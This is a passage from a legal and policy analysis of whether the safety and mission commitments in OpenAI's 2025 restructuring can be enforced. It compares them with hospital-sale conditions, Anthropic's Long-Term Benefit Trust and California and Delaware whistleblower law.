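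HCA also cited the email from Stein's lawyer to argue that the attorney general's office had understood the narrow meaning in 2018 and could not now insist on a broader one. Earp would not decide the case on that basis, partly because nothing showed that the office had told HCA of its view, but HCA can raise the argument again at trial. She noted that courts are more willing to allow this defense when the state is enforcing a contract than when it is using its governmental powers. OpenAI could try a similar defense if records showed that Bonta's office knew the company read "safety and security issues" narrowly and signed anyway. The defense would probably be weaker against a suit under charity law.

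The case still had no trial date after the ruling, according to The McDowell News' *Judge clears path to trial against HCA*, and Earp is retiring. In October 2026 HCA disputed the state's authority to enforce the agreement at all. Julie Mayfield, a state senator who leads a group that wants HCA replaced, called this "grasping at straws" (North Carolina Health News' *7 years after Mission deal, HCA disputes state’s authority* (2026)). The agreement expressly lets the attorney general sue, though the two sides disagree about whether Stein first gave Dogwood proper notice.

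The suit is now almost three years old, and HCA's ten-year promise ends in early 2029. After that, a shortage of qualified staff can excuse the company from continuing a service. A final judgment could therefore come when little time is left on the strictest part of the promise.

The suit also depended on who was elected to succeed Stein as attorney general. Buncombe County, where Mission Hospital stands, tried to join the case because it worried that his successor might lose interest. The court refused and called that worry "mere speculation", as quoted in WHQR's *Buncombe County can't be part of Stein's lawsuit against HCA* (2024). The next attorney general, Jeff Jackson, continued the case, though the agreement did not require him to.

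### What HCA changed without a trial

Other disputes with HCA ended sooner. The monitor, Affiliated, listed HCA's charity care policy as a potential breach in its reports for 2023 and 2024. It dropped the issue from its report for 2025 after HCA improved the policy and joined a statewide program on medical debt. Talks with Dogwood and the attorney general's office led HCA to extend its commitment to provide surgical services at Highlands-Cashiers Hospital, 828newsNOW reports.

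Both disputes concerned promises written in more detail than the clause on Mission Hospital. The agreement included the full charity care policy, with help for patients earning up to 400% of the federal poverty line. Stein's office had also added a definition of surgical services at the local hospitals. The clearer wording probably helped, but two examples are too few to prove it, and these concessions may have cost HCA much less than rebuilding a cancer department would.

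Clear data do not always settle whether a condition has been broken. HCA promised to continue a rehabilitation program for injured workers, but the program treated nobody after 1 April 2025. HCA says the program has not been discontinued, because it could start again if an employer signed a contract. Coyne called it "functionally discontinued". Under the agreement's review process, Dogwood expected to give HCA formal notice of the problem by 28 October 2026, almost 19 months after the last patient, and the two sides would begin formal discussions only after that notice.

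### The Verity bankruptcy

Conditions on hospital sales have firmer legal backing in California than in North Carolina, because a California nonprofit needs the attorney general's approval to sell a hospital to a for-profit buyer. In 2015 the hedge fund BlueMountain Capital took over a Catholic chain of six hospitals, later called Verity Health. Among other conditions, the attorney general required two of the hospitals, O'Connor and St. Louise, to offer emergency services for ten years. Verity filed for bankruptcy on 31 August 2018.

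Santa Clara County offered Verity $235 million for its O'Connor and St. Louise hospitals but would not accept the 2015 conditions. Attorney General Xavier Becerra tried to stop the sale, citing wording in the conditions that bound every later owner. Judge Ernest Robles called his reliance on that wording "an impermissible attempt to expand his regulatory authority" (quoted in The Source on Healthcare's *AB 2036 Seeks to Rectify a Loophole in California AG Merger Oversight*). Robles ruled that Becerra had no authority over a sale to a county, and that Verity could sell the hospitals "free and clear" of the conditions under section 363(f) of the Bankruptcy Code. The sale closed on 1 March 2019, six months after the bankruptcy began (Becker's Hospital Review's *Bankrupt California hospital chain closes $235M sale*). Patients probably lost little, because the county wanted to run the hospitals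 itself.

KPC Group, a private buyer, bid $610 million for Verity's other four hospitals. In September 2019 Becerra approved the sale on condition that the buyer keep St. Francis Medical Center open for ten years and the others for at least five or six. Verity argued that his conditions endangered the deal, and Robles again sided with Verity. Even so, the buyer never completed the purchase, and one of the hospitals, St. Vincent, closed in January 2020.

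When Verity found a new buyer for St. Francis, Becerra set 21 conditions, and the company challenged three of them, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Robles overruled Becerra again, but the parties then settled. Prime Healthcare bought the hospital free of the disputed conditions, and Robles withdrew his ruling (U.S. Bankruptcy Court order). Becerra gave up those conditions but avoided a precedent that other companies could have cited. Another buyer, AHMC Healthcare, agreed to keep two Verity hospitals open for five and a half years (Becker's Hospital Review, *California AG conditionally approves sale of 2 hospitals to AHMC Healthcare*).

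As Verity's history shows, an attorney general can require an owner to keep a hospital open for ten years, but cannot make a bankrupt owner solvent or force anyone to buy the hospital. If OpenAI failed, its creditors would likewise want the highest price for its models, with as few restrictions as possible. The Bankruptcy Code allows a nonprofit to transfer property only as other applicable law permits, which should help an attorney general protect the Foundation's shares. But that protection does not cover ordinary for-profit companies such as the PBC, which runs the business.

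### A billing promise in Minnesota

Enforcement went much more smoothly in Minnesota, where hospitals have an agreement with the attorney general on how they deal with patients who owe them money. It requires a discount for uninsured patients with incomes under $125,000. In November 2026, Attorney General Keith Ellison announced that Hendricks Community Hospital Association had miscalculated the discount and that his office had secured more than $170,000 in refunds and debt reductions (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison secures more than $170K in refunds and medical-debt reduction*, 2026).

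Anyone with the formula and a patient's bill can check whether a hospital gave the right discount. State law also required the discount, so the hospital would have gained little by disputing the agreement. The sum was small and the agreement was not a condition of a sale, so the case is weak evidence of whether a large company would give in as easily over an expensive promise.

### How OpenAI's agreement compares

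The table sets HCA's purchase agreement beside OpenAI's agreement with California.

| Feature | HCA | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable duties | Detailed for local hospitals; vague for Mission Hospital's level of service | Clear on reports, meetings and board seats; vague on safety decisions |
| Independent monitor | Yes, with an annual review | None |
| Regular compliance reports | Annual, from both HCA and the monitor | Annual report on the mission, but none on compliance |
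| Stated remedies | A court order to perform; no fines | None |
| End date | Ten years for the main service commitments | None |
| Did the business itself sign? | Yes, through an HCA subsidiary | No, only the Foundation |

Conditions seem easier to enforce when they set measurable duties. The state got results fairly quickly on charity care and hospital discounts, while undefined words in the Mission Hospital clause have led to years of litigation. Bonta could reduce the risk of similar litigation by agreeing with OpenAI on a written definition of "safety and security issues" before a dispute arises.

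A monitor would also help if the company could not choose it and had to give it records. Affiliated has published findings that residents, reporters and legislators can use, while the public does not know what OpenAI tells Bonta's staff. But a monitor at OpenAI would need engineers who could judge a model test, as well as access to board minutes.

Neither agreement has fines. In HCA's case, "There's no monetary penalties or anything like that", Dogwood's lawyer, Rachel Ryan, told Carolina Public Press. If HCA loses after years of litigation, the court will order it to do what it had already promised, so delay has few consequences for the company beyond legal fees and bad publicity. Federal regulators have more leverage because they can cut off Medicare and Medicaid payments. Mission made enough corrections in 2025 to keep those payments, but in July 2026 it was again at risk of losing them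 after repeatedly failing to fix threats to patient safety.

OpenAI's agreement is stronger in one respect, because the company cannot simply wait for it to expire.

### Where the comparison fails

Outsiders can check a hospital's commitment to run an emergency room much more easily than they can check whether OpenAI's directors followed the mission-only clause. Patients know how long they waited, nurses can count the patients in their care, and federal inspectors can apply a published standard. Compliance with the mission-only clause depends on what the directors considered when they made a safety decision, which outsiders can rarely see. OpenAI's promises to publish a report or appoint a director are closer to the hospital commitments in how easily they can be checked, but they do less for safety.

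Delayed enforcement would also be less useful for AI safety. If a court ordered HCA in 2028 to hire oncologists, the order would come too late for some patients but would still help others. A court could do very little about a dangerous AI model that criminals had copied three years earlier.

The OpenAI Foundation can replace the PBC's directors without going to court, while Dogwood can only negotiate with HCA or sue it. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board, whereas Dogwood's leaders do not run HCA. Dogwood published findings against HCA year after year, and there is no public sign that the Foundation has ever formally accused the PBC of breaking a promise.

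## Can these duties be removed later?

HCA's hospital promises expire, but OpenAI's agreement with California has no end date, and neither does a PBC's certificate of incorporation. A company can still amend its certificate, and the parties can end the agreement, so how long a safety mission lasts depends on who has to consent to a change.

### Leaving PBC status

A Delaware PBC can become an ordinary corporation by deleting the public benefit from its certificate. The board proposes the amendment, and the stockholders vote on it. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required the approval of two-thirds of the voting stock for a company to become a PBC, leave the form or rewrite its stated benefit. On 16 July 2020 Delaware cut the threshold to a simple majority, according to Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation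 Law* (2020). The state also ended a special right that let dissenting stockholders make the company buy their shares at a price set by a court.

The change was mainly meant to help companies become PBCs, but it also made leaving easier. In a PBC with 100 million voting shares, blocking an exit used to take just over 33 million shares and now takes 50 million. The section of the Delaware Code that contained the special vote now covers only mergers with nonprofits, so the general rules on amending a certificate apply. A company can still write a higher threshold into its certificate.

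A PBC can also keep its status and rewrite its mission, as Anthropic has done, or merge into an ordinary corporation. Directors are still PBC directors when they propose any of these steps, so they have to weigh the existing mission first. A sincere belief that the company needed more conventional terms to attract investors would probably satisfy the lenient test in section 365(b).

### How xAI dropped its status

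Elon Musk incorporated xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to a Delaware PBC. The company's stated aim was a "material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required an outside assessment and a public report on that impact every year, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

xAI gave up the status in May 2024, as state records cited in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* show. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission, in an earlier case that he later dropped.

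The change became widely known only in August 2025, when CNBC reported it. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit whose lawyers also work on Not For Private Gain, had found the filings. According to a news summary on Dailymotion, Musk's lawyer still called xAI a PBC in a May 2025 court filing against OpenAI, and xAI never published the impact reports that experts would have expected.

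The Nevada records were public, but apparently hardly anyone looked at them for more than a year. A listed company could not drop these duties so quietly, because federal securities rules require it to tell stockholders about the proposed change before they vote and to report the amended certificate within days. Publicity would not necessarily stop a founder who controlled the vote, though.

### The locks on OpenAI's mission

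OpenAI Group PBC needs the OpenAI Foundation's written approval for six kinds of change, which the California Attorney General lists in paragraph 7 of the agreement:

- amending the PBC's corporate governance guidelines
- amending Article III of its certificate, which contains the mission and the mission-only clause
- selling the company or its material assets
- issuing more Class N stock
- creating other stock that votes on directors, with exceptions for a class called Class B
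- amending the certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of the Class N stock

The PBC would have to amend Article III to give up its PBC status, so it could not do that without the Foundation either.

The Foundation must also give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to certain changes. Not For Private Gain found a matching duty in the Delaware statement, except for moves of headquarters. The notice requirement covers fewer changes than the approval requirement, as the table shows.

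| Change | Foundation's approval | 21 days' notice to California |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting or deleting the PBC's mission | Required | Required |
| Deleting only the mission-only clause | Required | Open to dispute |
| Selling control of the company | Required | Required |
| Selling material assets while control stays the same | Required | Not required |
| Materially reducing the rights of Class N stock | Required if the change disproportionately harms the holder | Required |
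| Changing the governance guidelines | Required | Not required |
| Weakening the SSC's contract | Required, because the Foundation is a party | Not required, but the state must get a copy of material amendments |
| Moving a headquarters out of California | Not listed | Required |

OpenAI might be able to delete the mission-only clause without giving advance notice. The notice requirement refers to a change in "the PBC mission", and OpenAI could argue that a rule about what directors may consider is not part of the mission. Bonta could reply that deleting the clause would violate paragraph 8, which states that the certificate contains it. But without advance notice, he might have to make that argument after the clause had been deleted.

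The Foundation must also notify the state before it materially changes the SSC's authority, but the agreement sets no minimum notice period, so one day's notice might satisfy it.

### What 21 days' notice gives the state

The notice period starts only when the attorney general has a complete notice. If the Foundation sent one at 6 p.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, it would count as filed on Tuesday, and the Foundation could consent from 23 March. A notice that omitted a material fact would not count as filed, so an attorney general could gain time by showing that the Foundation had left out, for example, a valuation or a side agreement with the buyer.

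However, the agreement does not expressly give the attorney general a veto. Once the 21 days have passed, the Foundation can consent over his objection. The state's best textual argument is that paragraph 20 makes the Foundation pay the costs of "making the determination", which might imply a power to refuse. But the agreement does not specify what happens if the determination is negative. The Delaware Department of Justice likewise describes its own condition as advance notice, not approval. California's law on hospital sales, by contrast, expressly requires the attorney general's consent.

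An attorney general who opposed a change would have to negotiate or ask a judge to block it temporarily, arguing that the Foundation's directors were about to breach their duty to the mission. Three weeks is enough to file that request but very little time to analyze a complex deal. Jennings's review of the 2025 restructuring took more than a year.

OpenAI cannot end the California agreement alone, because paragraph 27 requires written consent from both sides. But a future attorney general could agree to end it without a judge's approval or a public hearing, though the Delaware statement would remain in place.

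The approval requirement has a similar weakness. The nine people who sit on both boards could propose a weaker mission as directors of the business and approve it as directors of the charity.

### If the Foundation gave up its Class N stock

The Foundation keeps its approval right and its power to choose the PBC's directors only while it holds the Class N stock. (Anthropic's nonvoting Class N shares are unrelated.) Under paragraph 2 of the agreement, the Foundation's board decides whether to ever give up its Class N stock.

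If the Foundation consented to give up its right to approve changes to the mission-only clause, the clause would remain in the certificate, but the PBC's board and stockholders could then delete it without asking the Foundation. The state would not get 21 days' notice of that deletion, because it is entitled to notice only before the Foundation consents to something. OpenAI could therefore remove the clause in two steps, and the attorney general would need to intervene at the first step.

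Some other terms do not depend on Class N stock. The PBC would still have to provide the Foundation with staff and research under a contract it could not end without the Foundation's consent. The SSC's approval right comes from a separate, unpublished contract, so outsiders cannot tell how long it lasts. If the PBC ignored the committee, the Foundation could sue but could no longer dismiss the board. The duties to publish reports and meet state officials would also continue, but the Foundation would have much less power to enforce them.

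The agreement does not define "change of control", but giving up the stock would probably count as one, so the attorney general should get 21 days' notice. He could also argue, as OpenAI's critics did over the 2024 plan, that control serves the mission better than any sum of money. Nothing public suggests that the Foundation plans to give up the stock.

### OpenAI's planned public offering

OpenAI filed confidentially for an initial public offering in June 2026, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). In September, Not For Private Gain cited reports that the company planned to list in 2027 or sooner.

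A company can keep a draft filing private until 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. OpenAI does not appear to have published its filing by early December 2026, so the public cannot check whether the draft preserves the Class N stock or the SSC's contract. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm in its first mission report that both would survive. It also wants the Foundation to publish its written approval of any step in the offering that requires it.

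Companies often rewrite their certificates when they go public, and new investors may want a say in who runs the business. If OpenAI offered shares that let holders vote on who becomes a director, it would need the Foundation's approval under paragraph 7 and would break its promise in paragraph 2 that only the Foundation appoints directors. OpenAI could avoid the problem by selling shares without that vote.

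If OpenAI went public and left the Foundation's rights intact, those rights could become somewhat safer, because OpenAI would have to describe them in a prospectus and investors could sue if the description was misleading.

EyesOnOpenAI wants Bonta to act before the offering. In May 2026 the coalition asked him to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and make sure the nonprofit received what it was owed. That timing makes sense because a court would be even less willing to undo the restructuring after thousands of public investors had bought shares.

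### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has no controlling charity and no comparable agreement with a state. Its main structural protection is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds Class T stock. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, this stock at first let the trust elect one of five directors and would later let it elect two and then three. Anthropic tied these increases to dates and to the amount of money it raised.

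According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the trust has had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors since February 2026. Anthropic writes in its *Form S-1* (2026) that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove these directors, who are a majority of the board.

The word "generally" allows an exception for one of the four seats. If the trust chooses a director for that seat, or removes that director without cause, a board committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to an employee vote. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese article based on TechCrunch's reporting, describes this procedure, which explains why the Associated Press credited the trust with only three seats of its own.

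Suppose the trust wanted to give that seat to someone who favored pausing development. The committee, which the founders will probably control, could send the choice to the staff. Employees might support the trust out of concern for safety, but many also own shares that a pause could make less valuable. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's employees sided with Altman against the board in 2023.

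The trust's majority also depends on filling its seats. In early October 2026 the board had three directors chosen by the trust, three chosen by stockholders and one vacancy, which the trust had left open since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Although the trust had the right to a majority, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could have broken a tie between the two groups under the certificate then in force, according to loops.

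The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating committee. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. Zinner reports that one of the five positions was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The four trustees in October were the global health expert Neil Shah, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trust could survive unchanged while its trustees choose directors who put little weight on catastrophic risk.

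### Who could change the trust?

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that most changes would need the trustees' agreement. But a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power.

The certificate in force in October 2026 contained no such override. Class T stock could become ordinary common stock only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes of stockholders agreed. loops concluded that any way to dismantle the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published at that point.

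Anthropic changed its structure again for its November listing. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that in September the company asked shareholders to approve the Class F share that gives the founders their voting majority. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) quotes Anthropic describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

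Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus lets the founders overrule the trust if employees side with them. He expects the trust to run the company only after enough founders have left. If he is right, the trust is a strong defense against outside investors but a much weaker one against Anthropic's current leaders.

Dropping PBC status would be harder than outvoting public investors, because the board must first propose the amendment and directors chosen by the trust could refuse. If they agreed, the founders' votes would be enough under Delaware's default rule, although employees hold Class E stock with its own vote on certain protections. If most of the founders cannot agree among themselves, the Class F votes generally follow those of the Class A stockholders (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Public investors could then have real influence over the outcome.

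### A less interested attorney general

Voters in California and Delaware elect their attorneys general, and a successor could leave the 2025 conditions in place but not enforce them. OpenAI might then miss a report or give incomplete notice without consequence. Outside groups such as EyesOnOpenAI can only ask the attorney general to act.

Failing to enforce the agreement would be easier to reverse than terminating it. A later attorney general could start enforcing it again, though too late to prevent changes that had already taken effect. Delaware's attorney general could also act if California's did not.

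Other states can help only under their own laws. Stan reports that in June 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general was investigating OpenAI over matters such as user safety, data and child protection. Most of them have no rights under the 2025 conditions and no authority over the Foundation's board.

### Moving to another state

A company can also change the law that governs its directors by reincorporating elsewhere. Neuralink, Musk's brain implant company, moved from Delaware to Nevada in February 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down his $55.8 billion pay package at Tesla (AP News' *Elon Musk's Neuralink moves legal home to Nevada* (2024)).

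Since 2022, a Delaware corporation has generally been able to convert into another state's corporation if its board and the holders of a majority of its voting stock approve. The Delaware Supreme Court made such moves harder to challenge in *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025). It applied the business judgment rule to TripAdvisor's planned move to Nevada, even though stockholders argued that the directors and the controlling stockholder would benefit from Nevada's weaker liability rules.

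For OpenAI Group PBC, the Foundation could stop a reincorporation in another state by replacing the directors who proposed it. The attorney general has less protection against one. The 21-day notice covers moving a headquarters out of California, but the PBC could become a Nevada corporation without leaving San Francisco. If it copied its mission and the Class N rights word for word into the new certificate, it could argue that it didn't have to give notice. But the new certificate would be subject to different rules on directors' duties, and Delaware's courts would no longer be the natural place to enforce it.

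If the Foundation itself reincorporated in another state, the effect on Delaware's oversight would be more serious, because Delaware's attorney general supervises it mainly as a Delaware nonprofit. California would keep its authority. At Anthropic, the founders' votes could be enough to pass a reincorporation under the default rule, but the board would have to approve it first.

### Federal pre-emption

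Congress can override (pre-empt) state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for a federal statute to replace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and as of early December 2026 Congress appears not to have passed a general statute pre-empting state AI laws.

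A typical pre-emption statute would probably not affect PBC or charity law, because neither is specific to AI. Section 365 applies equally to an AI developer and an eyewear company, and California supervises food banks under the same act as the OpenAI Foundation. The 2025 moratorium proposal made an exception for some generally applicable laws. SB 53 would be much more vulnerable to pre-emption because it regulates AI developers specifically. Losing it would also weaken any shareholder oversight claim that relied on it.

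The 2025 conditions are a harder case because OpenAI could argue that a state agreement on when it may release a model amounts to AI regulation. The state could rely on *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995). The US Supreme Court held there that a federal ban on state regulation of airlines' prices and services did not stop customers from suing an airline for breaking its own contractual promises, but did block their claims under a state consumer fraud law. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI made its promises to a government with power over it. But if Congress used similar wording for AI, California's contract claims could survive while the unfair competition claim it filed in November 2026 failed.

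## Is an employee who reports a breach to a state official protected?

If OpenAI broke one of its 2025 promises, or a PBC's directors neglected its mission, some employees would probably know before any state official did. They could report it to an attorney general, who can receive information from anyone and decide whether to investigate. The attorney general cannot stop the company from firing an employee for reporting, but whistleblower law might, depending mainly on which law the employee had reason to think the company was breaking.

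Section 1102.7 of California's Labor Code requires the attorney general to run a whistleblower hotline for reports of violations of statutes, rules and regulations, and of a corporation's breaches of fiduciary duty to its shareholders, investors or employees. Section 1102.5 forbids retaliation against employees who report violations of statutes, rules or regulations, but it does not mention fiduciary duty. An employee could therefore be fired for reporting a breach of fiduciary duty to the hotline and have no claim under section 1102.5.

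OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General has no provision on employees who report a breach, so they have to rely on employment law for protection.

### What section 1102.5 covers

California's general whistleblower law, *Section 1102.5* of the Labor Code (2024), applies to employees in every industry. An employer may not retaliate against an employee for giving information to a government or law enforcement agency if the employee has "reasonable cause" to think it shows that someone broke a state or federal statute, or a local, state or federal rule or regulation. The same protection covers a report to a supervisor, or to a colleague with authority to investigate.

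Bonta's office is a law enforcement agency. Jennings's office probably qualifies too, because the section does not require the agency to be in California. A newspaper does not qualify, so an employee who gave the same information only to a reporter would not have this protection.

The employee can be wrong about the violation if the belief was reasonable. In *Killgore v. SpecPro Professional Services* (2022), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court revived the claims of an environmental consultant who had objected that his instructions for an assessment broke federal rules. It also held that he could be a whistleblower even though raising such problems was part of his job, which matters for AI safety staff because their ordinary work includes reporting dangers. The employee also does not have to cite a statute. In *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019), a California appeals court held that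 a prosecutor could pursue his claim even though he had never told his superiors which law he thought they were breaking.

The California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023) that a report can count as a disclosure even if the recipient already has the information. OpenAI therefore could not defeat an employee's claim just by showing that it had mentioned the same incident at a quarterly meeting with Bonta's staff.

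Protection is less certain for an employee who reports a violation before it happens. Section 1102.5 protects employees who report information that "discloses a violation" and does not expressly cover a violation that is about to happen. An engineer who learns on Monday that the company will release a dangerous model on Friday would want protection before the release. The section separately protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would violate a statute or regulation, but most people who learn of a bad decision have no part in carrying it out.

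### Is a broken contract or internal policy enough?

Reporting a broken contract or internal policy is usually not enough by itself to protect an employee. In *Patten v. Grant Joint Union High School District* (2005), a California appeals court held that one of a school principal's several complaints, a request for more staff to supervise students, concerned a routine safety issue and did not disclose a violation of law. In *Mueller v. County of Los Angeles* (2009), another appeals court rejected a firefighter's whistleblower claim because his complaints concerned his department's own personnel policies.

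An AI safety researcher could easily end up in the principal's position. Suppose she writes to Bonta that her team needs 20 more people to test a model properly and that management has refused. She may be right, and the shortage may be dangerous, but she has not identified anything the law requires the company to do.

The result can change if the broken promise also involves a violation of a statute or regulation. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), an inspector said that his employer fired him for objecting to shipments of defective aircraft parts. The California Supreme Court let him sue because federal regulations required safe manufacturing. In *Holmes v. General Dynamics* (1993), an employee had warned that a defense contractor was breaking its contracts with the US government. An appeals court found the public policy he needed for his claim in a federal statute against false statements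 to the government. Both cases involved wrongful discharge, a related claim that judges created, but an employee suing under section 1102.5 would also have to connect the broken promise to a statute or regulation.

OpenAI's agreement with California is a contract, although one party is a state official. An employee could argue that its conditions are a state "rule", because the attorney general set them while supervising a charity. OpenAI would answer that a rule applies generally and an agency adopts it through a public process, whereas the agreement covers one company and needed the company's consent. OpenAI's argument is probably stronger, because courts have read the list in section 1102.5 quite literally. In *Edgerly v. City of Oakland* (2012), an appeals court held that reports about violations of a city's charter and rules fell outside the section, which then referred only to state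 and federal law. The legislature later added local rules and regulations.

### Would a Delaware statute count?

The mission-only clause and the balancing duty depend on Delaware law, so it matters whether "state or federal statute" means a statute of any state or only of California. No published California decision appears to settle this.

The text slightly favors the broader reading. The legislature wrote "laws of this state" in SB 53's whistleblower section, in the same part of the Labor Code, when it meant California alone, but wrote only "state" in section 1102.5. OpenAI could reply that California's legislature wanted employees to help enforce California's laws, and that *Edgerly* read "state" narrowly. But the court in *Edgerly* was distinguishing state law from city law and had no reason to consider another state's statutes.

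Even if Delaware statutes count, they contain only some of the state's law on directors. Judges developed the duties of care and loyalty, and the mission-only clause is a term of one company's certificate of incorporation. An employee who reported a breach of the clause could argue that the directors also violated section 141(a) of the General Corporation Law, which makes the board's authority subject to the certificate. A court might accept this argument, or might reject it because it would turn every breach of a certificate into a statutory violation.

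The employee's reasonable belief might not solve this problem. It excuses a mistake about whether the directors broke a law, but a court might not extend it to a mistake about which laws section 1102.5 covers.

### Turning a broken promise into a statutory violation

An employee has two main ways to connect a breach of the California agreement to a statute, one of which is charity law. According to The Markup (2025), a deputy attorney general wrote to OpenAI in December 2024 that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose". If the Foundation gave up shares for less than they were worth, or signed a contract that enriched one of its directors, an employee could reasonably suspect a misuse of charitable assets.

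Charity law covers safety decisions less well. California's Supervision Act mainly gives the attorney general powers and requires charities to register and file reports. No section of it forbids a charity's directors to ignore a warning about an AI model. The Corporations Code sets standards for nonprofit directors, but OpenAI could argue that they do not bind a Delaware nonprofit.

The Unfair Competition Law is a more promising California statute because it covers misleading public statements. Suppose OpenAI tells customers that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop any release, and an employee knows that management overruled the committee last week. Reporting only the broken contract might not be protected, but the employee can also report a misleading public statement. If OpenAI had said nothing in public, the employee would have to argue that the breach was unfair or broke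 some other law.

Bonta's November lawsuit makes this argument easier because he accused OpenAI of violating the Unfair Competition Law through its testing. An employee who sends his office evidence of another unmonitored test could reasonably suspect a violation of the same statute. Section 1102.5 also protects people who give information to a public body conducting an investigation, but they too need reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

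The wording of the report could still affect the outcome, because a court would want evidence that the employee suspected a violation of law at the time. "OpenAI is misleading its customers about who can stop a release" is better evidence than "OpenAI has broken its promise", even if both describe the same event.

### Proving retaliation, and what an employee can win

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and the outcome of such disputes often depends on what each side has to prove.

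California's rule favors the employee. Under section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, she must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the employer's decision against her, even if it wasn't the main reason. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have made the same decision for legitimate reasons. The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that courts must use this test instead of an older one that was harder for employees. The plaintiff said he had lost his job after reporting that his supervisor told him to mix paint in the wrong colors so that a store could not return it.

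Suppose an engineer reports a suspected violation to Bonta on 4 January 2027, and the company fires her on 1 February for missing deadlines. She did miss two deadlines, but an email shows that her manager was angry about the report. The email would probably satisfy her part of the test. The company would then need strong evidence that it fires people for missing two deadlines. She might also benefit from section 98.6, a related law that presumes retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days, because the company fired her 28 days after the report.

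An employee who wins can recover lost pay and other damages, and the court can award attorney's fees. While the case continues, she can ask the court for an order protecting her job. The employer may owe her a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large AI company. An employee generally has three years to sue, or one year to complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, who can order reinstatement.

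Money may not fully replace what the employee loses. Much of an AI researcher's pay can be in stock that has not yet vested, and its future value is hard to prove. A researcher on a work visa may also have to leave the country if she cannot quickly find another job.

### Delaware's narrower law

The Delaware Code's *Whistleblowers’ Protection* chapter is broader than California's law in some ways. It covers independent contractors and expressly protects people who report a violation that is "about to occur". Its list of public bodies includes statewide elected officials, such as Delaware's attorney general.

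But a violation is defined much more narrowly, as a serious deviation from one of two kinds of standard. The first kind protects people from health, safety or environmental hazards and must come from a law, rule or regulation. The second covers financial management and accounting, and can come from the employer's own rules if they protect someone from fraud or misappropriation.

Delaware might therefore protect an employee who reported that a charity had broken its own accounting rules, but it would not protect one who reported that an AI company had broken its own safety rules. The balancing duty and the mission-only clause are rules for directors' decisions. The employee would have to argue that one of them was a standard for protecting people from safety hazards to bring it within the definition. That argument is a little easier for the mission-only clause because it mentions safety, but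 a certificate of incorporation is not a law or regulation.

The burden of proof is also heavier in Delaware, where an employee must show that the report was the "primary basis" for the employer's action. The engineer who missed two deadlines might win in California and lose in Delaware, because her report contributed to the decision but may not have been the main reason for it. An employee who reported a violation to the employer only orally must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the conversation happened. Employees have three years to sue, and those who win can get reinstatement, back pay, damages and sometimes legal costs.

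Incorporating in Delaware does not bring all of a company's employees under this law. The internal affairs doctrine covers directors and owners, not ordinary employment, so an engineer in San Francisco would normally rely on California law even if she sent her report to Jennings.

### Protections for AI developers' employees

SB 53 makes more safety problems reportable. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can use section 1102.5 to report a violation of SB 53, such as a large developer's failure to follow the safety framework it must publish, or a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. "Covered employees", a smaller group responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report dangers that break no law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. These dangers must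 come from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. SB 53's whistleblower section, published by FindLaw, sets the same burden of proof as California's general whistleblower law. It also requires judges to consider whether retaliation would deter others from speaking up when they decide on a temporary order to protect an employee. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with their directors and officers every quarter, but must withhold a report from anyone accused in it. SB 53 does not protect contractors, because legislators removed them from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

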